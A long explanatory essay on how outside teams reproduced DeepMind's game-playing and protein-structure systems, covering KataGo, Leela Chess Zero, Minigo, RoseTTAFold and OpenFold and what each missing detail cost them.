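David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, asked how much of the computation was necessary. He estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years and ELF about 74 GPU-years. His program, KataGo, passed ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the kind ELF used, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total. KataGo won 60–64% of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF under different time settings.

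To find where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and trained again for about two days. He then calculated how much longer the full version would have taken at each reduced version's learning speed.

| What KataGo added | Why it helps | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full searches on only some moves, quick ones on the rest | More finished games for the same computation, so more results to learn from | 1.37 |
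| Forced tries of unlikely moves, left out of the training data if they fail | The search finds surprising moves without teaching the network bad ones | 1.25 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | Distant parts of the board can affect each other | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | More to learn from each position | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | The network learns which area it misjudged, as well as that it lost | 1.65 |
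| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and small shortcuts | The network does not have to discover them | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five to explain. Wu suspects that some of the techniques help more in longer runs, and attributes part of the rest to differences in engineering. The first four techniques would apply to other games and account for a factor of about 3.6. The last two depend on Go and account for a factor of about 2.6.

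DeepMind's published recipe worked, but it took a huge amount of computation to produce a superhuman Go program. Pascutto had estimated 1,700 years of computing, and KataGo took 1.4, although it used a faster chip and a smaller network, and probably had a lower standard to meet. Wu could also test every change against strong programs released by Facebook and Leela Zero's volunteers, which Pascutto did not have in October 2017.

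### Leela Chess Zero before and after December 2018

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) announced the full AlphaZero paper on 6 December 2018, a year after the preprint. One replication, Leela Chess Zero, was under way for most of that year. Gary Linscott, a co-author of the leading conventional chess program, Stockfish, had adapted Leela Zero's code to chess. Like Leela Zero, the new project trained its networks with games from volunteers. Its record shows how far a team could get with the preprint, and gives some indication of how much the full paper's extra details helped.

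Tanksley and Wunsch write that Leela Chess Zero beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018. The headline of the report they cite describes the grandmaster, Andrew Tang, as defending humanity, so they may mean a single game. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, it won the fourth division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in August and came third in the division above. In the next season, which began in November, it won the third, second and first divisions in turn. It achieved much of this with a network from well before the full paper. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) describes that network as old and admits that the project had made no progress for almost six months.

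In DeepMind's full paper, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, winning 155 and losing six. Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, reported that on his own computer Leela's best networks already beat Stockfish 8 heavily, much as AlphaZero had, and lost slightly to the newer Stockfish 10. He was one user with a powerful graphics card, and results between Leela and Stockfish depend a good deal on hardware. Still, Leela's developers seem to have come close to AlphaZero's published chess result before they saw the full method.

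The full AlphaZero paper came with pseudocode for the training procedure. Within a day, Leela Chess Zero's developers published *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), which listed what they had been doing differently.

| Setting | Leela Chess Zero before | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a move the search has not tried | Estimated from the position before it | A loss |
| Exploration constant, on Leela's scale | Fixed: 3.4 in play, 5.0 in the latest training runs | 2.5, rising as the search goes on |
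| Random choice of moves in training games | Throughout the game | First 15 moves by each player |
| Games in the pool of training data | Last 500,000 | Last 1,000,000 |

The random moves add variety to the training games. If they continue to the end of the game, players accidentally lose drawn endgames, and the network learns to expect this from its opponents. The developers blamed this setting for most of Leela's poor endgame play. They had followed the preprint, and the text of the full paper repeated the mistake. Only the pseudocode showed that AlphaZero stopped making random moves after each player's 15th move.

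The exploration constant multiplies the bonus u, so a higher value makes the search try more alternatives. In the full paper it is no longer constant. After N simulations it is

C = 1.25 + ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652)

Leela's scores covered a range twice as wide, so 1.25 became 2.5. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero ran for each training move, C has risen only to 1.29, and after a million it is about 5.2. The change therefore has little effect in training but a large one in long match games. Leela's developers had already noticed that in a long search their program would settle on one move and never switch, and they had been planning a similar fix.

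The Leela Chess Zero developers spent about the next ten days trying the new settings. In its review of the month, the project judged that "AlphaZero parameters are good" but warned that changes in the middle of a run are hard to interpret. On 19 December, the developers then lowered the learning rate, a routine step that usually brings a jump in strength, and the network did get stronger. The review gives no Elo figure for the new settings, and their effect can't be separated from that of the lower learning rate.

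The tournament results don't settle the question either. Leela reached the TCEC final that season and lost to Stockfish by 49½ to 50½. In May 2019, with a network trained entirely after the disclosure, it won the next final by 53½ to 46½. The improvement is about 28 Elo points, but with only 100 games in each match the standard error is about 22, so it could easily be chance. Between the two matches, Stockfish's developers also kept improving their program, and Leela's adopted a new kind of network layer unrelated to DeepMind's paper.

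### What one missing detail cost Minigo

The Go teams had run into the same gaps. Tian and colleagues list the exploration constant and the virtual loss (a temporary penalty that keeps parallel searches from all examining the same move) as unspecified in both of DeepMind's papers. They filled these gaps by experiment. An exploration constant of 1.5 trained a clearly better network than 0.5 or 5.0, and a virtual loss of 1 did at least as well as any other value they tried. Minigo's developers had more trouble working out what value to give an untried move.

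A move the search has never tried has no average result (the Q in Q + u), so the programmer has to supply one. Pascutto had noticed on 20 October 2017 that the first AlphaGo paper didn't give this value. The AlphaGo Zero paper set it to 0, which means an even game on a scale from −1 to 1. When the player to move is behind, every untried move then scores higher than the ones already examined, so the search tries them all, while for a player who is ahead it hardly looks beyond the first decent move. Many programmers, including Minigo's, found this so odd that they used the value of the preceding position instead. One of DeepMind's main authors answered a question about it on the mailing list, but readers disagreed about what the answer meant.

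Minigo's developers did not suspect this setting at first, because they had many mistakes of their own to find. In their first run, on a small board in November 2017, they set up the network's normalisation layers incorrectly, but the network still learned to play reasonably well. ELF's team once mistakenly cut the weight of the policy term in the loss to 1/362, and their program still reached good amateur strength. This makes the method easy to get working but hard to debug, since a program with a serious error still learns and only stops improving somewhat early.

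By August 2018 Minigo had about 600 TPUs, and its developers believed they had matched the paper as closely as they could. Their programs reached professional level but remained weaker than ELF and Leela Zero. In September they tried a starting value of 0 on the −1 to 1 scale, which was how they interpreted the paper, but gave up after three days because training became unstable. They changed the virtual losses and then tried starting from professional games, but neither helped much.

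Midway through their fourteenth run, Minigo's developers read on Leela Chess Zero's forum that DeepMind had counted an untried move as a loss. The 0 in the paper was correct because DeepMind's search scored results from 0 to 1, but outsiders had read it on the wrong scale. Minigo's developers switched to counting untried moves as losses, and *Results* records that the network gained "dramatically in strength". It soon beat Leela Zero's network 157, the last one from before the ELF data, and for the first time a Minigo network could read ladders consistently. The log gives no Elo figure for the gain. The developers had also rebuilt their data pipeline at the start of this run, but the jump came after the switch. A new run that used the setting from the beginning ended slightly stronger.

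*Minigo* (2019), the project's paper, reports that the program then played evenly with Leela Zero and ELF after ten days of training on 800 TPUs. Leela Zero and KataGo managed without DeepMind's rule. Both instead start from the preceding position's value and subtract a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the likely moves, so an untried move counts as somewhat worse than the position it comes from. Minigo's developers needed DeepMind's rule or a workable substitute, but for several full training runs they used the preceding value without any penalty.

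## How a 30-minute talk became RoseTTAFold

Minigo's developers wasted several training runs because they misread one value in a detailed paper. The protein groups who wanted to rebuild AlphaFold 2 in December 2020 had only a talk by John Jumper, who led the project at DeepMind, on the second day of the online CASP14 meeting. CASP's programme listed the talk from 10:50 to 11:20 a.m. US Eastern time, followed by 15 minutes of questions and discussion. Ivan Anishchenko and Hahnbeom Park, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had presented their group's results at 10:00. Both later co-wrote the RoseTTAFold paper.

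### The five ideas in the talk

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five advances that DeepMind described at the meeting.

The most basic idea was to feed the network the multiple sequence alignment itself, instead of statistics on pairs of positions. Pair statistics cannot capture a pattern that involves three positions, and they mix in any unrelated sequences in the alignment. A network that takes the sequences as input can learn to ignore the unrelated ones.

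DeepMind had also replaced convolution with attention. A convolutional network, the standard tool for images, updates each point on a grid from the points next to it. This suits proteins badly, because residues 10 and 200 (biologists call the amino acids in a chain residues) may touch in the folded protein although 190 places separate them in the sequence. With attention, any position can draw on any other directly. Position i computes a score s for every position j, and then takes a weighted average of the information v that the positions offer:

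new value at i = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), where w(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k))

The second sum runs over all positions k, so the weights add up to 1. If residue 200 scores 3 and residue 11 scores 0, residue 200 gets about 20 times the weight, however far away it is. The network learns during training how to compute the scores.

AlphaFold 2 has two tracks that repeatedly update each other. One holds the alignment, and the other holds a table with an entry for every pair of residues. If the alignment suggests that residues 10 and 200 are close, the pair table records this, and when the network next reads the alignment it can give more weight to signs that their neighbours are close too. DeepMind's slides for the talk (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *AlphaFold 2*) describe a network that learns which residues are near each other while already reasoning from what it has learned so far.

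After the two tracks came an SE(3)-equivariant network, which refined the coordinates of the atoms. SE(3) is the mathematical name for all the ways of rotating and shifting an object in three dimensions. A function f is equivariant if rotating and shifting its input does the same to its output:

f(Rx + t) = R·f(x) + t

Here x is a set of coordinates, R a rotation and t a shift. A protein has no preferred orientation, so a network without this property would have to learn the same correction separately for different orientations. DeepMind's slides describe the protein's backbone as a "gas of 3-D rigid bodies". The network moves each residue as a separate block and has to learn that the blocks form a chain.

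Finally, DeepMind trained the system end to end. AlphaFold 2 produces the structure itself, and the error in that structure is passed back through every layer, so training adjusts every part to improve the final result instead of an intermediate quantity. Most earlier programs predicted distances between residues, and a separate procedure then looked for a structure that fitted them. But predicted distances can contradict one another. If a network predicts that residue A is 4 ångströms from B, B is 4 ångströms from C, and A is 12 ångströms from C, no structure fits.

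The slides had somewhat more detail than AlQuraishi allowed when he complained that the talk had almost none. They list the sequence databases and search programs, all public, and the physics software that tidied up the finished structure. They also show that the network took four templates (known structures of related proteins) as input. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, they describe manual work: the team added five sequences to the alignment and tried more models until it found a high-confidence one. A rival could therefore have assembled nearly the same inputs. But the slides show the network itself only as a diagram of its main blocks, with no list of layers, formula for the training error or training schedule. The first AlphaGo paper had given Go programmers all three.

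### What AlQuraishi could and could not guess

AlQuraishi was as well placed as anyone to fill in the rest. He had built one of the first end-to-end structure predictors, and his group had spent two years on networks that refine structures in three dimensions. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written within days of the meeting, he tried to work out the method but couldn't tell how many times the two tracks exchanged information, how the program got from a map of distances to coordinates, or how much the templates helped.

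AlQuraishi was also puzzled that, according to Hassabis, a single prediction took 5 to 40 graphics chips for hours or days, because he could see nothing in the design that would need so much computing. The amount used for training, which DeepMind put at about 16 TPUs (128 cores) for a few weeks, did not surprise him.

In July 2021 he could compare his expectations with the published method, which he had reviewed before publication. The table draws on his December account and on AlQuraishi (2021), *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*.

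| What the talk left open | What AlQuraishi expected | What DeepMind published |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two tracks exchange information | A few hundred times | 48 layers, in a network that can run up to four times per prediction |
| How the pair table affects the alignment track | A heavy exchange, with a full attention step between the tracks | A light one, in which the table only adjusts how much positions attend to each other |
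| Where the coordinates come from | The map of distances | The alignment track, from the row for the protein's own sequence |
| Why a prediction takes so much computing | Perhaps many random starting points | The network trains on short pieces of proteins but predicts whole ones |

He estimated the number of exchanges by squinting at the slides and got it about right, since 48 layers run four times make 192. The light exchange surprised him, as did the source of the coordinates, which he came to regard as the cleverest part of the design. The computation in some steps grows with the cube of a protein's length, so those steps take about 480 times as much computation for a protein of 2,000 residues as for the 256-residue pieces that DeepMind mostly trained on.

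The talk was also a poor guide to which parts mattered most. The equivariant network was one of the five main ideas that Baek and colleagues took from the meeting, but when DeepMind removed its geometric attention, accuracy hardly changed as long as the program could still recycle, which means feeding a finished prediction back into the network for another pass. Recycling was not among the five ideas. A team working from that list could have spent months perfecting the geometry without trying recycling, which made the geometric attention almost unnecessary.

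### trRosetta and the more open talks at CASP13

DeepMind had been much more forthcoming at CASP13. Its researchers gave the two talks that let many groups reproduce the first AlphaFold, and they freely answered questions at a poster session. AlQuraishi recalled that people left feeling they had gained good colleagues. Two years later, he worried that DeepMind would lose this goodwill by withholding details, and he asked it to post a preprint instead of waiting for journal publication.

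The Baker laboratory's trRosetta came out of this earlier round. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* lists it among the similar methods that followed the first AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi calls the two systems very similar. trRosetta used a neural network to predict the distances and relative orientations of pairs of residues, then passed these to Rosetta, the laboratory's modelling software, to build a structure. Anyone could use it through a public server. Another academic group released ProSPr, an open version of the first AlphaFold's distance network.

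DeepMind's openness accounts for only part of the difference between the two rounds. The first AlphaFold was a strong version of what other groups were already doing, so they had less to rebuild. AlphaFold 2 replaced most of that design, so they would have had more work even after a detailed talk.

Still, by December 2020 the Baker laboratory had already turned one DeepMind system into a working program of its own. The lab came second at CASP14 with methods built on trRosetta. It had training data, a server, and software that could turn predicted distances into a structure with all its atoms. But it lacked specialist staff. "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab," Minkyung Baek said in Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of Ewen Callaway's story for *Nature*. Baek, a computational chemist who had joined as a postdoc in 2019,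 led the work on RoseTTAFold.

### Why they tried

The talk could easily have discouraged the group. Baker remembered "doom and gloom" among academics, and asked how anyone could keep working on a problem that someone else had solved without disclosing the method. Baek felt that she had lost her job. AlQuraishi wrote that month that staying in the core field would be very risky for an academic group, and advised researchers who mainly wanted to do good to work on neglected problems instead.

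Baek was also excited to try the ideas in the talk. She, Baker and their colleagues started to discuss how they might get the same accuracy, and they have never claimed to have reached it independently. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, as GeekWire reported.

They also had a practical reason. Accurate predictions are valuable to Baker's laboratory, which designs new proteins, but it had no access to AlphaFold 2. Baker said there was "radio silence" after the talk and the burst of press coverage, and some researchers worried that a private company would keep the system to itself. DeepMind had ended its slides by promising a peer-reviewed paper, "as for CASP13", and saying that it was working on broad access. But it gave no date, and broad access might have meant much less than releasing the code. The precedent was not very reassuring either, since the main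 paper on the first AlphaFold had appeared in 2020, more than a year after CASP13.

Baek and colleagues write in their paper that they were also motivated by the question, raised by AlphaFold 2, of whether anyone outside a leading deep learning company could reach such accuracy. All these accounts date from the summer of 2021 or later, when the team already knew its attempt had gone well. The accounts are probably sincere, but people who gave up after the talk had fewer chances to tell reporters why.

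### From two tracks to three

Baek and colleagues started by building networks that combined the five ideas in different ways. DeepMind had said that the alignment track and the pair track exchange information but had not explained how in the talk, so the team tried many ways of connecting them and kept what worked.

This was slow, but unlike Minigo's developers, Baek's team had no specification to misread. It could judge every design by how well it predicted known protein structures.

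The search produced a two-track network that was considerably better than trRosetta. This is the best evidence of what the talk was worth to a capable group, since the network contained DeepMind's ideas in the team's own arrangement and little else that was new. (The group did not have to invent all the components. Other researchers had published an equivariant attention network in 2020, and Justas Dauparas, one of the RoseTTAFold authors, co-wrote a follow-up in February 2021.)

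In DeepMind's talk, AlphaFold 2 processed the alignment and the pair table first, and computed three-dimensional coordinates only afterwards. Baek and colleagues reasoned that the coordinates could help earlier, so they added a third track that the talk had not described. It holds a rough three-dimensional backbone and runs alongside the tracks for the alignment and the pair table. The network uses those two tracks to update the backbone, then uses the backbone to correct them, and repeats this through the main part of the network.

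A table of distances relates only two residues at a time. In three dimensions, the network can detect that several distant stretches of the chain have come together, or that a set of plausible distances makes an implausible shape. Baek told Kim in *Exclusive Interview* that RoseTTAFold often builds a structure and learns from it, while AlphaFold 2 builds one only at the end and so gets this feedback much less often. Her description fits the published design, in which recycling returns a finished structure to the network at most three times.

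The three-track networks were the best that the team tested. They beat two-track versions that had the same training data, similar attention layers for the alignment and the pairs, and a similar procedure for making predictions. The third track itself was therefore probably responsible, although differences in the layers or the procedure could also have contributed. The comparison also used CASP14 targets, whose structures the team could look up by then. The later blind test mattered because a group that tries many designs and keeps the best may end up with one that happens to suit the proteins it was tested on.

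The team also came close to recycling. It tried feeding finished predictions back into the network as templates, along with random samples of the alignment. Some of the new structures were more accurate, but the network's accuracy estimates did not reliably identify them. DeepMind had included recycling in the training, so AlphaFold 2 learned to improve a structure it had already partly worked out. Baek's team applied the idea to a network without that training and gained less from it.

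### Cropped proteins and two ways to finish

Memory was the main constraint. A pair table for 260 residues has 67,600 entries, while one for 1,000 residues has a million, and the network has to store many intermediate versions of the table during training. The team's graphics chips could not hold all of this for large proteins, so the team trained the network on crops, each made of two separate segments of the same protein with 260 residues in total. Using two segments allowed a crop to include residues from opposite ends of a long chain, which a single segment could not.

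To predict a whole protein, the program runs the network on many such crops and averages the results. This gave better structures than predicting the entire protein at once. Baek and colleagues suspect that cropping helps the network use the most relevant related sequences for each region. RoseTTAFold could take in only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment, and alignments often contain more than 10,000. The team had begun to test a way of using them all, and early results were promising.

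DeepMind, with far better hardware, had also started training on crops of up to 256 residues. The two teams' crop sizes were similar partly because both were short of memory and the first AlphaFold had already used crops. But AlphaFold 2 needed crops only for training and used the whole sequence to make a prediction.

RoseTTAFold can produce its final structure in two ways:

| | Through Rosetta | End to end |
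|---|---|---|
| Last step | Rosetta builds a structure from the predicted distances and orientations | A final equivariant layer outputs coordinates directly |
| What it produces | All atoms, including side chains | The backbone only |
| Time after the database search | 5 minutes on one graphics chip, then an hour on 15 processor cores | About 10 minutes on one graphics chip, for proteins under 400 residues |
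| Graphics memory for proteins over 400 residues | 8 GB | 24 GB |

The search for related sequences and templates takes about an hour and a half before either of these can start.

The Rosetta version was more accurate than the end-to-end version. Its final step, much like trRosetta's, uses the laboratory's own software, so end-to-end training had not yet given the team its best results. Baek and colleagues attributed the gap to limited memory, which kept them from fully optimising the end-to-end version, and to its lack of side chains. They expected it to catch up eventually. A group without years of work on Rosetta would have had only the less accurate version.

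Cropping also happened to make RoseTTAFold useful for predicting complexes of two proteins. The network had learned to handle a gap between two segments of a chain, so the team could give it two different proteins and ask for the structure of the pair. Although it had trained only on single proteins, in many cases it placed the two together correctly. The usual procedure was to model each protein separately and then try to fit them together as rigid objects. RoseTTAFold predicts them jointly, so each can change shape to fit the other, and a prediction took about 30 minutes. DeepMind's slides had listed such complexes among the problems the field still had to solve.

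### From the talk to publication

The team entered RoseTTAFold in a blind test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after Jumper's talk. CASP would not run again until 2022, so they used CAMEO, which continuously tests public prediction servers on structures that have not yet been released. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold outperformed the other servers on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty.

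The preprint followed in mid-June, and that month the laboratory opened a server where anyone could submit a sequence. *Science* published the paper on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's. By then users had submitted over 4,500 proteins to the server, according to the Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, and the team had also released its code. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but for about a month it was the best structure predictor available to outside scientists.

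A working version was already in the blind test two months before DeepMind published its method, so the design clearly came from the talk and the team's own experiments.

### Other attempts to rebuild AlphaFold 2

Other people also began to rebuild the system before July 2021. One group of volunteers started an open-source version on GitHub and planned to fill it in as details emerged. They organised over a chat server and gathered about 3.5 terabytes of alignments for training. They borrowed from new papers for the parts that the talk had left open. Their method for processing alignments came from Facebook's MSA Transformer, a network published in February 2021 that AlQuraishi believes Facebook developed in parallel with AlphaFold 2. They based the final refinement on a speculative blog post by Fabian Fuchs, one of the inventors of the equivariant attention network.

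Nobody knew which version of the network was right, so the volunteers' code let a user choose between several kinds of equivariant network, add convolutions, or change the order of the layers. One contributor trained a modified form of the main network with trRosetta's setup and reported competitive results, but it predicted distances between residues, as the first AlphaFold had, rather than a finished structure. When Baek's preprint appeared, the volunteers took it as confirmation that an end-to-end design could work and began to follow it. A month later DeepMind released its code, and they turned to translating that.

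Allan Costa and colleagues posted a preprint in early June 2021, about two weeks before RoseTTAFold's. They took the MSA Transformer, which had already been trained on large numbers of alignments, and trained a second network to turn its output into three-dimensional coordinates, without trying to rebuild all of AlphaFold 2.

RoseTTAFold seems to have been the only complete system built from the talk to come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy before DeepMind published. The group that built it had already finished second among more than 100 groups at CASP.

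## How close RoseTTAFold came and what the full release added

Baek and colleagues describe RoseTTAFold's accuracy as "approaching" that of DeepMind at CASP14. The size of the remaining gap is hard to judge because no blind test included both systems.

### The gap on the CASP14 proteins

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS at CASP14 was 92.4, higher than its mean because it predicted a few targets poorly. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts the mean at about 88 over 96 targets and equates this with a backbone error of roughly 1.5 ångströms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure and reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

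The lead was especially clear on the hardest targets. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on these, while the second-best predictions were below 60, which means they had little more than the overall shape right. In August 2020 the assessors knew DeepMind only as group 427, and one of them, Nick Grishin, told a meeting that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. After that meeting, another laboratory contributed an extra target, a receptor from a single-celled organism. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it and the next best groups about 55. (Grishin later co-wrote the RoseTTAFold paper.)

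Baek's team ran RoseTTAFold on the CASP14 targets months after the contest. The program's Rosetta and end-to-end versions both clearly beat the two best automatic servers and the laboratory's own second-placed entry, but were clearly worse than AlphaFold 2.

The team made this comparison with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM-score = (1/L) · Σ 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

Here L is the number of residues, d is the distance between a residue's predicted and true positions, and d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein and is about 5.9 ångströms for 250 residues. Suppose one program places every residue of a 250-residue protein 0.9 ångströms from its true position, and another places each one 1.9 ångströms away. Their TM-scores are 0.98 and 0.90, but their GDT_TS scores are 100 and 75. Two programs with similar TM-scores can therefore differ greatly in fine detail, where AlphaFold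 2 was so unusual.

The two systems' errors can also be roughly compared in ångströms. RoseTTAFold estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, and those it rated above 0.8 out of 1 on the CASP14 targets had an average error of 2.6 ångströms. AlphaFold 2's figure of 1.5 ångströms covers all its targets. The two figures may define error slightly differently, but RoseTTAFold's excludes its low-confidence predictions, so the full gap was probably larger than they suggest.

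The conditions were also unequal. Baek's team had hindsight, but RoseTTAFold's predictions were fully automatic. AlphaFold 2 competed among the groups that CASP allows to intervene by hand, and DeepMind did so for ORF8.

RoseTTAFold's accuracy, like AlphaFold 2's, depended less on the number of related sequences in the alignment than trRosetta's did.

### New proteins and unsolved crystals

RoseTTAFold did not have the advantage of hindsight in CAMEO. The servers it beat on the 69 medium and hard targets included Robetta, which ran the laboratory's own trRosetta; two established public servers, IntFOLD6-TS and SWISS-MODEL; and BestSingleTemplate, a baseline that models each protein on a single known structure. The result shows that RoseTTAFold was better than the tools biologists could already use, but not how close it came to AlphaFold 2, which did not compete.

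Baek and colleagues also tried RoseTTAFold on experiments that had stalled. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the phases of the waves, which are needed to calculate the structure. One remedy, molecular replacement, takes approximate phases from a model of a similar protein, but it fails if the model differs too much from the true structure.

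The team took four sets of crystal data that molecular replacement with known structures had failed to solve. The data came from a cattle enzyme, a bacterial enzyme, a bacterial surface-layer protein and a protein secreted by a fungus. RoseTTAFold's models solved all four, and trRosetta's solved none. For the bacterial surface protein, the best related structure already known covered only 38% of the sequence. In that region, 95 residues of RoseTTAFold's model lined up with the final structure, with an average error of 0.98 ångströms, compared with 54 residues and an error of 1.69 ångströms for the related structure.

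In a fifth case, the team had a low-resolution map from cryo-electron microscopy and needed the shape of one part of a protein complex. The closest match in the database covered only 14 of that part's 167 residues and was probably a chance resemblance. RoseTTAFold's prediction fitted the map, while trRosetta, given the same alignment, got the overall fold wrong.

These cases are few, but they are good evidence of practical value because nobody had the solved structures when the team made its predictions. Success in them does not require AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though. Molecular replacement can work with a model that is partly wrong, and the team gave more weight to the parts it expected to be accurate.

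### Why a gap remained

Baek and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the remaining gap. Their hardware had limited the size of the networks they could try. DeepMind might have had a better network design or a better measure of error for training. DeepMind had also reported using several graphics chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold made one pass through its network.

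DeepMind's paper made it possible to check the last of these. At CASP14, AlphaFold 2 ran its main network several times with different random selections from the alignment, a procedure called ensembling. Jumper and colleagues later found that accuracy was the same or almost the same without it. They give these times for one model on one V100 graphics chip, not counting the database search:

| Length of protein | With ensembling, as at CASP14 | Without ensembling |
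|---|---|---|
| 256 residues | 4.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 384 residues | 9.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,500 residues | 18 hours | 2.1 hours |

AlphaFold 2 runs five models and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score, which takes about five and a half minutes for a protein of 384 residues. The end-to-end version of RoseTTAFold takes about ten minutes for proteins under 400 residues, on a cheaper chip. The code DeepMind ran at CASP14 was slower than the published version, which helps explain reports that AlphaFold 2's predictions took days. But most of that extra computing added almost no accuracy, so it cannot explain much of the accuracy gap between the two systems.

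DeepMind's code also used memory efficiently. Without ensembling, it could handle proteins of about 1,300 residues on a chip with 16 GB of memory, while end-to-end RoseTTAFold needed 24 GB for proteins of more than 400 residues. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi writes that he had expected DeepMind to solve problems with brute computing power, and that the truth was almost the opposite. The software engineering impressed him most, and he thought universities would find it harder to copy than the hardware.

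Training hardware still mattered. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on its 128 TPU cores for about a week, then for four more days on longer pieces of protein, while Baek's team was short of memory. Judging how much the design mattered requires looking at what DeepMind published on 15 July 2021.

### What the paper and code added

The AlphaFold 2 paper and its supplement ran to more than 70 pages and included pseudocode. Several important parts of the system were not among the five ideas that Baek and colleagues had taken from the talk.

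One is a way of keeping the distances in the pair table from contradicting one another. DeepMind did not force the network to make them consistent. Instead, whenever the network updates its entry for one pair, it looks at the pairs that complete a triangle with it. In simplified form, one of these steps is

change to entry (i, j) = Σ a(i, k) · b(j, k)

where the sum runs over every third residue k, and a and b are quantities that the network calculates from the entries for those pairs. Another step uses attention to do a similar job.

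The paper also gave the formula for the training error. DeepMind lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue k, measures how far each atom i is from its true position, and repeats this for every residue:

error = average over all k and i of min(d(k, i), cap)

The cap limits how much any one distance can count. Suppose the network predicts both halves of a protein correctly but bends the hinge between them the wrong way. If the whole prediction is lined up with the true structure once, both halves look wrong. If it is lined up on a residue in each half in turn, that half matches, so the network learns that only the hinge needs fixing. The formula also penalises mirror images, which a table of distances cannot do because a protein and its mirror image have the same distances.

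DeepMind also generated extra training data. It first trained a network on known structures and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 proteins, most of which had no known structure. It then kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from them and 25% from experiments. The new network was given only pieces of the proteins and thinned-out alignments, so it had to reach the old network's answers from less information. According to Jumper and colleagues, this improved accuracy considerably.

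DeepMind also hid or altered some of the amino acids in the alignments and trained the network to predict the originals, which taught it how related sequences vary. To train the network for recycling, DeepMind varied the number of passes at random and corrected the network only on the last pass, which added little to the training time.

The next table shows what happened when DeepMind removed parts of the system. The entries on geometric attention and hidden amino acids follow AlQuraishi's interpretation of the results.

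| What DeepMind removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Geometric attention | Very small, if recycling stays |
| Geometric attention and recycling | Large fall, especially with few related sequences |
| Either kind of triangle step | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Training on hidden amino acids | Large fall for proteins with few related sequences |
| BFD, a very large sequence database | Mean GDT_TS down 0.4 |
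| MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples | Mean GDT_TS down 0.7 |
| Both databases | Mean GDT_TS down 6.1 |
| The final physics-based clean-up | No fall in GDT_TS |

The evidence on recycling alone is less clear. Jumper and colleagues write that it "contributes markedly to accuracy". AlQuraishi thinks accuracy hardly changes without recycling as long as the geometric attention remains, but one of his readers objected that DeepMind's chart shows a considerable drop.

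The databases mattered because AlphaFold 2 needs enough related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 and improves little beyond about 100. When one database was removed, the other could usually make up for it, but accuracy on a few proteins fell by more than 20 points. Neither database was secret, and several other CASP teams also used BFD.

Experts disagreed about how much of this was new. Carlos Outeiral (2021), in *AlphaFold 2 is here*, was disappointed to find no surprises. He thought the ideas were strictly those DeepMind had presented at CASP14, and that engineering and computing power had made the difference. Georgy Derevyanko, who led an open attempt to rebuild the system, had described its main elements to him right after the meeting. AlQuraishi was more impressed after reading the paper than before. He saw enough in it for six or seven solid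 machine learning papers and thought many of its innovations had nothing to do with computing power or engineering.

Outeiral is right that a specialist could get the broad design from the talk. But the extra training data and the hidden amino acids are more than engineering, and both made a measurable difference. Baek's team lacked several of these parts, which explains the gap better than computing power alone. Outeiral's point about the computing needed to find the design is stronger. DeepMind must have tried and discarded many versions, and the computing needed to train the final one does not include what those versions used. Coulom had made the same observation about AlphaGo.

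### Retraining AlphaFold 2

DeepMind had released everything needed to run AlphaFold 2, but not the training code or the alignments used to train it. Biologists could predict structures immediately, while researchers who wanted to adapt the design to a new task or find out how it learned had to rebuild the training process themselves.

AlQuraishi's group and its collaborators did this with OpenFold. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, report that they copied the published network exactly, so that DeepMind's weights also work in their program. They then trained new weights from scratch. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, gives OpenFold a mean GDT_TS of 73.8 on 90 protein domains from CASP15 (2022), against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of them. (These proteins were different from those at CASP14, so neither score is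 comparable with the median of 92.4.)

OpenFold was still training during much of CASP15, so matching AlphaFold 2 took roughly a year from DeepMind's release. Baek's team had entered RoseTTAFold in a blind test five and a half months after the talk. OpenFold's developers had far more information but a harder target, because they wanted to equal AlphaFold 2, while Baek's team could stop at a system that was clearly better than the existing ones.

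OpenFold's developers also used AlphaFold 2's own weights to predict the structures of about 270,000 proteins for the extra training data, because the full procedure would have cost too much. OpenFold is therefore a retraining of a published design, not a replication in the sense used for RoseTTAFold or the Go programs.

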